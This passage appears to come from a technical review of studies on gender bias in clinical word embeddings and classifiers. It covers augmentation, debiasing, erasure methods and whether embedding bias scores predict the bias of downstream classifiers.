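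The results of the first study are even less stable. If we rank the embeddings by how far the neutralised false negative rate ratio falls below 1, the correlation with the direct-bias score is 0.32 for the SVM, 0.95 for the random forest and −0.63 for the neural network. The embeddings and their scores are the same in all three cases, so the apparent relationship between score and effect depends on the learning algorithm.

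Four embeddings are too few for a two-sided test of their rankings to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways. If no scores are tied, one of these orders matches the direct-bias ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 8.3%. The tie between word2vec and Clinical-BERT raises this minimum to 4/24, or 16.7%. With five embeddings and no ties, it would be 1.7%.

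Both papers report finding no correlation between the score and the size of the effect, but with so few embeddings, these results cannot rule out even a strong correlation. Still, someone choosing between word2vec and BioWordVec for a fairer depression classifier would have picked word2vec because of its lower direct-bias score. Its neutralised classifier changed its answer about eight times as often as BioWordVec's.

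Neutralised training may also exaggerate the embedding's influence. If the gender difference is the sum of the embedding's part, E, and the training notes' part, T, neutralised training should give the same E as the average of original and swapped training. The table below compares the two estimates of E for the 2023 SVMs, assuming that all the changes counted in each mismatch ratio went in the direction of its letter. Values are in percentage points, and positive values are towards women.

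| Condition | Embedding | T | E | Found after neutralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | word2vec | −0.5 | +4.5 | +25 |
| | BioWordVec | +0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| | BERT | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| | Clinical-BERT | −1 | 0 | −7 |
| Alcohol abuse | word2vec | −10.5 | +2.5 | +2 |
| | BioWordVec | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| | BERT | −12.5 | −1.5 | +3 |
| | Clinical-BERT | −6.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

For depression, neutralised training had a larger effect than expected with every embedding, especially word2vec. This is probably because a classifier trained without pronouns cannot learn to ignore them. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how much the Google News vectors would bias a normally trained classifier, which had a mismatch ratio of 4%.

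Another possible reason is that the researchers tuned each classifier separately, so the neutralised version may have a differently shaped decision boundary. The papers don't report which settings the tuning selected.

### How uneven labels outweighed the embedding

Most of the positive training notes for alcohol abuse are about men. All four embeddings led to classifiers that favoured men, including word2vec and BERT, which lean towards women for depression.

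Swapping the gender words in the training notes reversed the result. After the swap, most of the positive notes contained "she", and all four classifiers favoured women. The same happened with substance abuse, where the training set has the same imbalance. The result reversed in all eight comparisons, as one would expect if the classifiers had learned the association mainly from the training notes.

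The values of E and T support the same conclusion. For alcohol abuse, T is between 4 and 12.5 percentage points towards men, while E is at most 3 points in either direction. For substance abuse, T is also larger than E with every embedding.

The researchers could have balanced the labels only by discarding most of the data. The collection has 13 positive alcohol notes about women, and using ten from each gender would have left 20 positive notes for training.

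After neutralised training, the directions for both conditions match the embeddings' lean for depression, which is female for word2vec and BERT and male for BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah take this as evidence that clinical embeddings associate alcohol and substance abuse with men. But leftover words such as "wife" can still carry the imbalance in these notes. For each gender, the two conditions also have the same number of negative notes, probably the same ones, so if words in those notes determined the direction, they would do so for both conditions.

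The substance abuse results are the least reliable because the test set has only 15 positive notes, two of them about women. A true positive rate ratio of 0.92 can mean that the classifier found 13 cases in one version and 12 in the other. Even BERT's ratio of 0.75, the lowest for this condition, amounts to a difference of at most three notes.

With word2vec embeddings, swapping the gender words in the training notes raised the F1 score for substance abuse from 0.58 to 0.71, even though the swap added no medical information. The published figures for training on swapped notes and on neutralised notes are also identical in all four columns (0.92, 0.65, 0.06 and 0.71). The match may be a coincidence in a small test or a copying error.

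### What gender-swap augmentation achieved

Training on the original and swapped notes together removed nearly all the mismatches. The mismatch ratio, averaged over the four conditions and four embeddings of the 2023 study, fell from 4.6% to 0.4%. For alcohol abuse with BERT, it fell from 14% to 1%. The highest remaining ratio was 2%, for other psychiatric disorders with BioWordVec.

The 2022 results are less uniform. After augmentation, all the false negative rate ratios were 0.90 or higher, and those for the SVM were all 0.97. But the ratio for BioWordVec with the neural network fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.92, and the ratio for word2vec with the random forest barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90.

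Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah report that augmentation did not reduce predictive performance. This is true on average, as the mean F1 score of the 16 classifiers rose by 0.02, but only nine improved and seven got worse. For alcohol abuse, the score fell with three of the four embeddings, most with BioWordVec, from 0.75 to 0.70. The largest gain was from 0.57 to 0.74, for other psychiatric disorders with word2vec. Fairer treatment alone cannot explain a gain that large, because the original classifier gave different answers for only 2% of the pairs.

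The test understates how much accuracy augmentation could sacrifice. Every test note appears once as female and once as male with the same correct answer, so gender cannot improve a classifier's accuracy. But men in this collection are more likely to have an alcohol label, so a classifier that ignores gender loses information that could help it classify real patients' notes. To measure that loss, researchers have to test on the hospital's original notes.

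Augmentation also doubles the training set, which lengthens training, and it can produce nonsensical sentences. A survey, *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), gives the example of a sentence about a woman's hot flashes during menopause that becomes a sentence about a man's.

### Does it help real women and men?

In a follow-up from Utrecht, *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues (2024) compared real patients as well as counterfactual pairs. They trained depression classifiers on BioWordVec vectors of 715 MIMIC-III notes. The negative examples included notes about patients with other illnesses, which makes the task more realistic. They split the notes into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this five times with different splits.

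Augmentation reduced the mismatch ratio from 4% to 0%, and the F1 score was 0.70 with augmentation and 0.69 without it. For depression, this is better evidence than the earlier studies provide that augmentation does little harm to accuracy. But the ratio of recall for women to recall for men stayed at 0.79. Calculated on counterfactual pairs, it would have been 1.00, because both versions of every note received the same answer.

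The researchers conclude that augmentation did not fix the most important measure, the ratio of the lower recall to the higher, but it is unclear whether there was anything to fix. Their test found no significant difference in recall between women and men. Each test part has only about 12 positive notes about women and 13 about men, so recall can easily differ by chance, and a difference in either direction pushes the ratio below 1. If the true recall were 60% to 70% for both genders, and the researchers calculated the ratio for each part before averaging, chance alone would produce a ratio of about 0.8.

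The same study has clearer results for a second task, based on 4,280 admissions to a psychiatric department in Utrecht. The classifier used Dutch notes written up to the first day of an admission to predict whether the patient would be involved in a violent incident during the next four weeks. Such incidents occurred in 12.4% of the men's admissions and 7.5% of the women's. Before augmentation, the false positive rate for women was 0.45 times the rate for men. Afterwards the ratio was 0.52, so the rate for men was still almost twice the rate for women. The mismatch ratio fell from 8% to 3%.

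Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues also neutralised both the training and the test notes. The mismatch ratio was then necessarily 0% for both tasks, because neutralising makes the two versions of a note identical. Neutralising only the training notes, as in the earlier experiments, does not guarantee this. With both sets neutralised, the F1 score for depression was 0.68, not significantly different from the original 0.69.

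They also interviewed eight clinicians about which kinds of fairness matter. For a system that alerts doctors to possible depression, all five clinicians who were asked said that a classifier should give the same answer when only the gender words change. But when they had to choose between measures, they preferred equal recall most often and identical answers least often. Four of the five did not consider it unfair for a classifier to use gender. For predicting violence, none of the six clinicians who were asked rated identical answers as important. Augmentation mainly makes answers more consistent when gender words change, which is the measure these clinicians valued least.

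A larger study of children's notes also suggests that changing gender words is not enough. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, fine-tuned a clinical language model to predict anxiety from notes written before the first diagnosis. They used data from five age groups at a hospital in Cincinnati, with about 3,700 to 5,100 training patients in each. In every group, half of the girls and half of the boys had an anxiety diagnosis, so gender alone could not predict the label. Still, the model missed a larger share of cases among girls than among boys in all five groups, by 9 percentage points on average.

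Ive and colleagues then replaced names and gendered pronouns in the training notes with neutral terms and tested the models on the original notes. The average gap grew from 9.2 to 10.4 points, based on the figures in their results table. An increase this small could easily be due to chance, especially as the models were right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The notes about boys and girls differed in much more than their pronouns. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average, and in the youngest group they came more often from specialist departments such as neurology. Ive and colleagues report that the gap narrowed by 27% when they instead removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words. The gap fell from 13 points to 2 among the five-year-olds but rose from 8 to 14 among the ten-year-olds.

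## Does changing the embedding make clinical classifiers fairer?

To test whether an embedding's gender associations make a classifier unfair, researchers can alter the embedding's gender information and train the same kind of classifier on the same notes and labels. If the difference between women and men in the classifier's results then shrinks, the alteration is the likely cause. Comparing ready-made embeddings cannot answer the question because they differ in other ways too. The Google News vectors and BioWordVec, for example, differ in training text, vector length and vocabulary as well as in gender associations, and any of these could explain why their classifiers behaved differently.

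If the patient's gender can still be predicted from the altered vectors, an unchanged performance gap between genders is little evidence about whether the embedding contributes to it. If the alteration damages the medical content of the vectors, the gap may shrink only because the classifier now performs worse on the gender it used to perform better on. Retraining a neural network also shifts its errors a little, so the change in the gap must be larger than a new random seed would produce.

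### 57 prediction tasks on frozen vectors

*Hurtful Words* reports a large test of this kind. The paper's clinical BERT predicted 28 outcomes from MIMIC-III notes, including kidney failure, pneumonia and "any chronic disease", once from the notes of the whole stay and once from the first note alone. It also predicted death in hospital, which brought the total to 57 tasks.

They split the notes into stretches of up to 512 word pieces. For each stretch, they took the vectors from BERT's last four layers for a marker at the start of the input. They added the patient's age and three scores for severity of illness, then trained a small neural network on the result. As in the Utrecht experiments, they kept BERT frozen.

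Recall differed significantly between women and men in 13 of the 57 tasks and was higher for men in 8 of them. Specificity differed in 20 tasks and was higher for men in 16. The share of patients flagged differed in 25 tasks, and the classifier flagged a larger share of women in 16 of them.

At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps in 57 tests, so 13 is more than chance would explain. The evidence that recall favours men is much weaker, because if each of the 13 gaps were equally likely to favour men or women, a split of 8 to 5 or a more uneven one would occur about 58% of the time.

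The appendix repeats the count with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Six recall gaps, 23 parity gaps and 16 specificity gaps remain, but their reported directions are hard to trust. The appendix reports that men have the advantage in 30% of the six recall gaps and 67% of the 23 parity gaps, and no whole number of tasks gives either percentage. Only nine parity gaps favoured men before the correction, so at most nine of the 23 could do so afterwards. For patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, the number of recall gaps rises from 33 to 35, although a correction can only remove significant results. The counts before and after the correction probably come from different calculations. Some recall gaps between women and men seem to be real, but it is unclear which gender they favour.

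Different disease rates can produce these gaps even when the embedding is perfectly neutral. In the whole-stay notes, 38% of the men and 26% of the women have coronary heart disease. (The published table swaps these two figures, since only this assignment reproduces the overall rate of 32.7%.) Suppose a classifier gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 60%, and that these risks are exactly right for both genders. To match the disease rates, 45% of the men and 15% of the women must be in the high-risk group. If the classifier flags this group, it finds 71% of the sick men but only 35% of the sick women, because a larger share of the women's cases is in the low-risk group.

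### Adversarial debiasing

The same researchers then tried to remove gender from the vectors by adversarial training, in which two networks train towards opposite goals:

1. Give BERT two passages from patient notes with some of the words hidden, as in its ordinary training.
2. Pass the vector of the opening marker to two small networks, called discriminators. Each predicts the gender of the patient in one of the passages.
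3. Adjust the discriminators to make their gender predictions more accurate.
4. Adjust BERT in the opposite direction, so that its vectors make the gender predictions less accurate.
5. At the same time, adjust BERT to predict the hidden words, and whether the two passages belong together, so that the vectors keep their medical content.

BERT's own training therefore minimises

L = L_words + L_passages − λ × L_gender

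where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the importance of hiding gender. The study used λ = 1. Afterwards, the researchers froze the debiased BERT and trained the 57 classifiers again.

| Gap between women and men | Original vectors (share favouring men) | Original vectors, corrected for multiple tests | Debiased vectors (share favouring men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 (62%) | 6 | 9 (56%) |
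| Parity | 25 (36%) | 23 | 25 (36%) |
| Specificity | 20 (80%) | 16 | 20 (70%) |

The fall from 13 recall gaps to 9 is weak evidence of an improvement. Only statistically significant gaps are counted, so a tiny change in a borderline gap can add or remove one. When the researchers used the same method to hide whether patients spoke English, the number of recall gaps that remained significant after correction rose from one to five.

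Debiasing did not change the number of parity gaps, although it should have had its clearest effect on parity. If the vectors contained no information about gender, the predictions would depend on gender only through age and severity of illness, and most parity gaps should have shrunk.

The likely reason is that the debiased vectors still contained most of the gender information. A new network could predict the patient's gender from them with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before debiasing. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) *Hurtful Words* suggests that the discriminators may have been too weak for a network as large as BERT. They also appear to have received only the last layer's vector, while the 57 classifiers used the last four layers, so gender information could have survived in the other three.

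The experiment therefore shows that this form of debiasing failed. It doesn't show what would happen to the gaps if gender were really gone.

Removing gender information completely could even harm patients. If a classifier flagged 32 of every 100 women and 32 of every 100 men for coronary heart disease, it could find all 26 women who have the disease but would miss at least 6 of the 38 men who do. The researchers suggest applying adversarial training to the final classifier instead, where it could target equal recall for women and men.

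### Subtracting a direction from BioWordVec

Static vectors allow a simpler alteration called hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced together with the direct-bias score. It subtracts from each neutral word's vector w the part w_B that lies along the gender direction, and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, applied this to BioWordVec. They calculated the gender direction from seven word pairs, such as he/she and uncle/aunt, and made a separate set of vectors debiased for race. One neural network used the vectors to make predictions from MIMIC-III notes, and another used 17 clinical measurements taken over time. A logistic regression combined the two predictions.

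Their experiments included gender, but the fairness results they present are for race and insurance. For disorders of lipid metabolism, such as high cholesterol, the debiased vectors narrowed the differences between ethnic groups in true positive and true negative rates and improved accuracy. For deaths in hospital, they compared patients by type of insurance, using the vectors debiased for race as a stand-in. The gap in true positive rates widened slightly, and the gap in true negative rates narrowed.

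Chen and colleagues also left the embedding unchanged and set a separate decision threshold for each group. This generally narrowed the gaps more than debiasing did, but it also reduced accuracy more. A difference in error rates can therefore shrink without any change to the embedding, whatever caused the difference.

The effects of debiasing on accuracy are strangely large. For the classifier that used only notes, the AUROC for death in hospital fell from 0.841 to 0.790, while the average for 25 conditions rose from 0.771 to 0.831. Subtracting a few directions from 200-entry vectors adds no information, so the size of the improvement is hard to explain. If the original vectors had different lengths, the rescaling may have mattered more than the subtraction. Testing the classifier with rescaling alone would have checked this. The reported drop in AUROC for sudden deterioration, from 0.879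 to 0.331, is probably a misprint, because 0.331 is far below chance and a related accuracy measure improves.

Even without such side effects, hard debiasing would remove only part of a pronoun's influence. In the Google News vectors, the gender direction accounts for roughly 55% of the squared length of the differences between defining pairs. If the same share holds for "she" and "he", removing that direction leaves a difference about two thirds as long as the original. A classifier can respond to this remaining difference even though the direct-bias score is zero.

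### Adding knowledge about women

A group at the Technion in Israel argues instead that medical embeddings should keep gender information because it helps with diagnosis. The group sees the problem as embeddings learning from research in which women are under-represented. For example, women are 51% of the liver cirrhosis patients at Maccabi, a large Israeli health provider, but only 30% of the participants in trials on the disease.

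Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, therefore gave more weight to trials that included more women. They trained word2vec on 16,772 abstracts of clinical trials and repeated each abstract according to the number of female participants:

| Women in the trial | Copies of the abstract |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 100 | 10 |
| more than 100 | 20 |

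A neutral embedding, trained on one copy of every abstract, served as the comparison.

In the first test, a classifier received the vectors of two diseases and predicted whether they tend to occur together in women, based on Maccabi's records. The AUROC rose from 0.81 with the neutral embedding to 0.86 with the gender-sensitive one. This is a clear improvement for women, but it can't show whether the classifier became fairer without a matching result for men.

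The other two tests used MIMIC-III. The average error in predicting length of hospital stay fell from 4.66 to 4.59 days for women and from 4.64 to 4.60 days for men. For unplanned returns to intensive care, the AUROC for women rose from 0.67 to 0.69, roughly level with the AUROC for men. Of the experiments that changed an embedding, this one comes closest to closing a gap between women and men.

It is less clear that the added weight on women's data caused the gain. The copying also makes the training text much larger and gives more weight to large trials, whatever their ratio of women to men. A trial with 150 women and 1,000 men gets twenty copies, while one with 90 women and no men gets ten. Repeating abstracts according to the number of men instead would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training and the emphasis on large trials.

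The results for individual diseases give another reason for doubt. If the method works by correcting under-representation, it should help most for diseases whose trials had too few women.

| Disease | Women among patients | Women in trials | AUROC, neutral | AUROC, gender-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic heart failure | 44% | 27% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 46% | 37% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
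| Systemic lupus | 83% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Obstructive sleep apnoea | 22% | 38% | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The improvements for lupus and sleep apnoea are statistically significant, although women were already over-represented in those trials. The improvements for the two heart conditions are not statistically significant. Agmon and colleagues also found that their embedding did better on average at every level of under- or over-representation.

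### TeDi-BERT: making old research resemble new research

Clinical trials have included more women over time, and TeDi-BERT, a later model from the same group, uses this trend. *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* describes how Agmon, Singer and Radinsky trained a very small BERT, with 128-entry vectors, on trial abstracts. A discriminator learned to tell abstracts from 2010–2013 from those of 2016–2018, while BERT's training made the two periods harder to tell apart. An additional penalty kept the vectors close to those of an ordinary medical BERT.

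The method is adversarial, like the one in *Hurtful Words*, but it hides the date of the research instead of gender. It is meant to make what the model learns from older trials resemble the findings of newer trials with more women.

The researchers then predicted MIMIC-III patients' length of stay from the names of their diagnoses, and their return to intensive care from the names of their diagnoses and drugs. The table shows these results alongside the earlier length-of-stay results. Lower errors and higher AUROCs are better.

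| Altered embedding | Task | Women | Men | Women's disadvantage before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-sensitive word2vec | Length of stay (error in days) | 4.66 → 4.59 | 4.64 → 4.60 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| TeDi-BERT | Length of stay (error in days) | 4.62 → 4.56 | 4.60 → 4.54 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TeDi-BERT | Return to intensive care (AUROC) | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By these figures, women and men gained the same amount, so the gender gaps did not shrink, although the TeDi-BERT paper claims they did. The gaps were already tiny, as 0.02 days is about half an hour. TeDi-BERT is a better embedding for these tasks, but these results don't show that it is fairer. The earlier method of repeating abstracts had worked with word2vec but did not suit BERT.

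The group also tried removing gender from an ordinary medical BERT using iterative null-space projection. They chose the 2,500 most feminine and 2,500 most masculine names of diseases and drugs, measured along the he–she direction, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. They then deleted the direction this classifier relied on, trained a new classifier, and repeated the process 35 times. By the end, a linear classifier's accuracy on other words had fallen from 93% to 37%.

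Predictions became worse on both tasks. For length of stay, the altered medical BERT did worse than a BERT not trained on medical text. The researchers conclude that removing gender is the wrong strategy because gender carries valuable clinical information.

However, if each round deleted one direction, the vectors lost 35 of their 128 dimensions, or 27%. Deleting 35 random directions might have done similar damage. The prediction models also received demographic details separately, and in the group's earlier study these included the patient's gender. Losing general medical meaning could therefore explain the poor results just as well as losing gender information.

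Finally, the researchers changed the mix of patients instead of the embedding, since women made up only 44% of the training set. Dropping men at random until the numbers were equal made predictions of return to intensive care worse for both genders, while adding artificial records of women improved them for both. Changing the embedding had affected women and men together in much the same way.

### Removing gendered words from the notes

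Minot and colleagues changed the notes instead of the vectors. They ranked every word in MIMIC-III notes by how differently it is used for women and men, then deleted words starting with the most gendered. This ranking comes from real notes, so it can be compared with the gender associations in an embedding. They made a second ranking from BERT, based on how close each word is to a set of female words and a set of male words.

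| Word | Gender rank in the notes | Gender rank in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| wife | 1 | 13 |
| f | 3 | 6,288 |
| husband | 4 | 860 |
| prostate | 5 | 2,196 |
| hypothyroidism | 12 | 17,831 |
| grandmother | 3,517 | 4 |
| cervical | 18,374 | 7 |

"Husband" reveals a lot about a patient's gender, while "grandmother" reveals little, because anyone can have a grandmother. "Wife" and "husband", which the Utrecht group left in its neutralised notes, are both in the top four. A debiasing method that relies on the embedding's own gender associations would concentrate on female words like "grandmother" and barely change "hypothyroidism", which is far more common in women's notes.

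The 268 most gendered words account for 10% of the total difference between women's and men's notes. Deleting them made a fine-tuned Clinical-BERT much worse at predicting gender. Its Matthews correlation coefficient fell from over 0.9 to about 0.2, where 0 is chance. How well it detected illnesses hardly changed. For atrial fibrillation in men, for example, the coefficient stayed at 0.48.

Minot and colleagues tested ten common conditions in detail. For six of them, the classifiers showed no notable loss in performance until the researchers had deleted words accounting for about 80% of the difference. By then, gender could be predicted no better than chance. The exception was urinary tract infection, where the classifier lost all its predictive power. That classifier had been weak from the start, and these infections are closely tied to anatomy.

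This is encouraging for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers became fairer, because the study doesn't report how the gap between women's and men's errors changed. The closest evidence is a check on 123 conditions, using a simple classifier based on word counts. Removing half the difference between women's and men's notes reduced accuracy, but the loss had little relation to the share of women among a condition's patients. The deletions therefore don't seem to reduce accuracy for one gender in particular, but any earlier gap could remain.

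Deleting words also can't make the notes equally informative about women and men. Markowitz (2022, *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*) analysed 1.8 million critical care notes from a large US hospital and found that physicians wrote more about emotions in women's notes and more about scientific and bodily diagnoses in men's. Even if the embedding has no gender associations, a depression classifier that relies on emotional language could therefore flag women more often, and a heart disease classifier could have more diagnostic information to use in men's notes.

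### Is the embedding the cause?

The embedding affects how well a classifier works, since better vectors improved predictions and damaged vectors worsened them. The evidence that it causes classifiers to treat women and men unequally is much weaker. In most experiments that reported figures for both genders, predictions improved for both or worsened for both. The readmission result with gender-sensitive word2vec is the main exception, and the extra training text might explain it. *Hurtful Words* counted unequal errors before and after trying to remove gender information, but most of it remained.

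The embedding could still cause part of the gaps. But a hospital that wants a fairer classifier has little reason to start by debiasing the vectors, because adjusting the decision thresholds changes the errors directly.

Newer methods could provide a cleaner test. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applies LEACE, one such method, to chest X-ray vectors to test whether erasing demographic information reduces leakage from the model. LEACE calculates the erasure in a single step and guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the erased attribute from the data LEACE was fitted on. Nonlinear classifiers might still recover it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) address this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* with a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors as similar as possible for both groups. They report less bias in deep classifiers, but on standard language benchmarks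 rather than clinical ones.

LEACE would suit the Utrecht classifiers particularly well. Researchers could apply it to each note's averaged vector rather than to single words, using the patients' recorded gender. This would address the gender information carried by "wife" and "hypothyroidism" as well as "she". A linear support vector machine would then have no linear trace of gender to learn from in its training notes. The test should use a medical condition that is about equally common in women and men, because erasing gender pushes the classifier towards flagging both equally often. As a control, researchers could erase something irrelevant, such as whether a patient's record number is odd or even. If the recall gap between real women and men shrank only when they erased gender, gender information in the vectors would be part of the cause. Repeating the test with an embedding that associates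 symptom words differently with gender would show how much of that information came from the embedding and how much from the notes.

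## Do embedding scores predict classifier bias outside medicine, and why might they fail?

The clinical studies compared too few embeddings to establish or rule out a link between embedding bias and classifier bias. Outside medicine, researchers have tested the link on many more embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. At the time, about a third of papers on bias in language processing dealt with word embeddings, but the team knew of no study that had checked whether a less biased embedding leads to a fairer application.

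### Making embeddings more and less biased on purpose

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two tasks. One was coreference resolution, which is working out which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to. The other was hate-speech detection, which is deciding whether a message, here a tweet, is abusive.

They tested coreference on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", with matching copies in which the pronoun has the other gender. A system is biased if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job. For English hate speech, they compared precision and recall between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. Each experiment went as follows:

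1. Train a word2vec or fastText embedding on Wikipedia (for coreference) or on tweets (for hate speech).
2. Calculate its WEAT effect size, which compares how strongly two sets of words, such as careers and family, are associated with men and women.
3. Freeze the embedding, train the task system on it and measure the gaps in precision and recall.
4. Make the embedding more or less biased and repeat steps 2 and 3.

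The team changed the bias in two ways. First, they deleted up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences that pair "she" with "housekeeper" reduces the bias, and removing those that pair "he" with "housekeeper" increases it. Second, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to move the finished vectors, for example pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and pulling it towards "analyst". They avoided subtracting a gender direction, the method Chen and colleagues used on BioWordVec, because earlier work had found that this barely changes which words are neighbours. They expected subtraction to lower WEAT without affecting the task.

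WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with classifier bias across the experiments. For coreference, they had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall with word2vec, but none with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers changed the trained vectors and negatively when they edited the training text. In Spanish, WEAT had no positive correlation for gender under any condition.

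The weaker results for fastText matter for medicine because BioWordVec was built with it. In fastText, a change to "housekeeper" also affects every other word that contains "house" or "keep", because they share letter sequences.

The choice of embedding could still affect the gaps, though. Before any modification, the hate-speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Some of this difference may be variation between training runs. If the rest is real, the choice of embedding changed which group had the higher precision, and WEAT scores still did not reliably predict the gaps.

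### Word lists taken from the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the word lists were the problem. The standard WEAT lists compare careers with family, or mathematics and science with art, while WinoBias uses occupations. An embedding can associate mathematics with men and still have a gender-neutral vector for "carpenter".

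They therefore took the lists from the test data. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they searched the tweets for characteristic words using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂ (word's share of all words in hateful tweets / its share of all words in all tweets)

A word that makes up 0.4% of the words in hateful tweets and 0.1% overall has a PMI of log₂ 4, or 2. They took the 40 highest-scoring words that appeared in at least ten tweets and selected the final list by hand. They found the words typical of each group of tweets in a similar way.

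The next table gives the rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, across 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

| Task | word2vec, standard lists | word2vec, matched lists | fastText, standard lists | fastText, matched lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
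| Hate speech, race | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

For coreference, matching the lists turned no correlation into a very strong one, even with fastText. For hate speech, it made little difference.

The coreference result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Katô and Miyao used the matched lists both to measure bias and to decide which vectors to move. In the standard condition, they moved words related to careers, family, science and art, and then tested the system on jobs. In the matched condition, they moved the job words themselves. The result shows that moving "carpenter" towards "he" shifts a coreference system's bias in the same direction, but not that WEAT could rank ready-made embeddings, which differ from one another in many other ways. Scoring the same 45 embeddings with both sets of lists would show how much of the improvement comes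 from the measurement alone.

### Why did hate speech stay unpredictable?

Katô and Miyao hypothesize that the two tasks use words differently. In a WinoBias sentence, the system has to link a pronoun to one of two job words, so the similarity between their vectors is directly relevant to the answer. A tweet that contains a hateful word may not be hateful, since the writer may be quoting an insult to object to it. WEAT measures associations between single words, so it misses this context. Katô and Miyao acknowledge that they couldn't confirm this explanation.

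Another possible explanation is the design of the tests. WinoBias compares copies of a sentence that differ only in their pronouns, whereas the hate-speech test compares tweets aimed at men with different tweets aimed at women, and one group may contain more obvious abuse. Gaps that come from the tweets' content don't depend on the embedding, so no embedding score could predict them. A hate-speech test with swapped gender words would help distinguish between the two explanations.

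There may also be a weak relationship in the hate-speech results. If an embedding associates a group with hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets linked to that group, which raises recall and lowers precision. With the matched lists, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the expected sign, although Katô and Miyao write that their results don't match this expectation well because the correlations are small. Since precision and recall usually trade off within a system, the eight correlations are closer to four independent results, and four would all have the expected sign by chance one time in 16. Opposite changes in precision and recall also tend to cancel in the F1 score, so a study that reports only F1 could miss the effect.

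Even for coreference, Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT instead of testing the application itself. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fit the stereotype. The system's training data probably explains much of this gap, because it contains more male pronouns than female ones and refers to men by their profession more often. Most of the gender difference in the Utrecht classifiers for alcohol abuse likewise came from the training notes.

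None of these experiments used the direct-bias score. Unlike WEAT, that score ignores signs, so it can't track a gap that changes direction. As researchers move job words from a stereotypical lean through neutral to the opposite lean, WEAT falls steadily from positive to negative, while the direct-bias score falls and then rises again.

### Contextual models

BERT-like models could behave differently, because training on a task usually changes the whole network. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 ready-made models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and found few significant positive correlations between bias measured in a model's representations and bias measured on tasks.

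They too tried matching the word lists, replacing pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones from a dataset of online comments. For gender, the correlation with toxicity in text the models generated rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlations for classifiers that detect toxicity or hate speech rose only from −0.12 to 0.04 and 0.17. This fits Katô and Miyao's pattern, in which matched lists help little when a classifier judges a whole passage. The 0.91 comes from about a dozen models, because some of the 19 can't generate text, so one or two unusual models could account for much of it.

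In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) replaced word lists with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from the model's vectors. Their score, called compression, is higher when the probe learns this more easily. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on differently edited training data and compared the compression score with the resulting gender gaps.

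For coreference, compression explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap, compared with 25% for a contextual version of WEAT. Most of the variation it explained was between models trained with gender-swap augmentation and the rest. The augmented models had compression scores of about 1.5 and gaps of about 2.3 points, while the others had scores of about 2 and gaps of about 7. It's less clear how well compression would rank models within either group.

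Their other task was predicting a person's occupation from an online biography. This is closer to phenotyping than coreference or hate speech detection is, because the classifier labels a whole text about one person. The probe did much worse on this task. The table shows how strongly the recall gap between women and men was related to the share of women in each occupation, where 0 would mean no relationship.

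| Training biographies | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Surplus gender discarded | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Smaller gender duplicated | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gender words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

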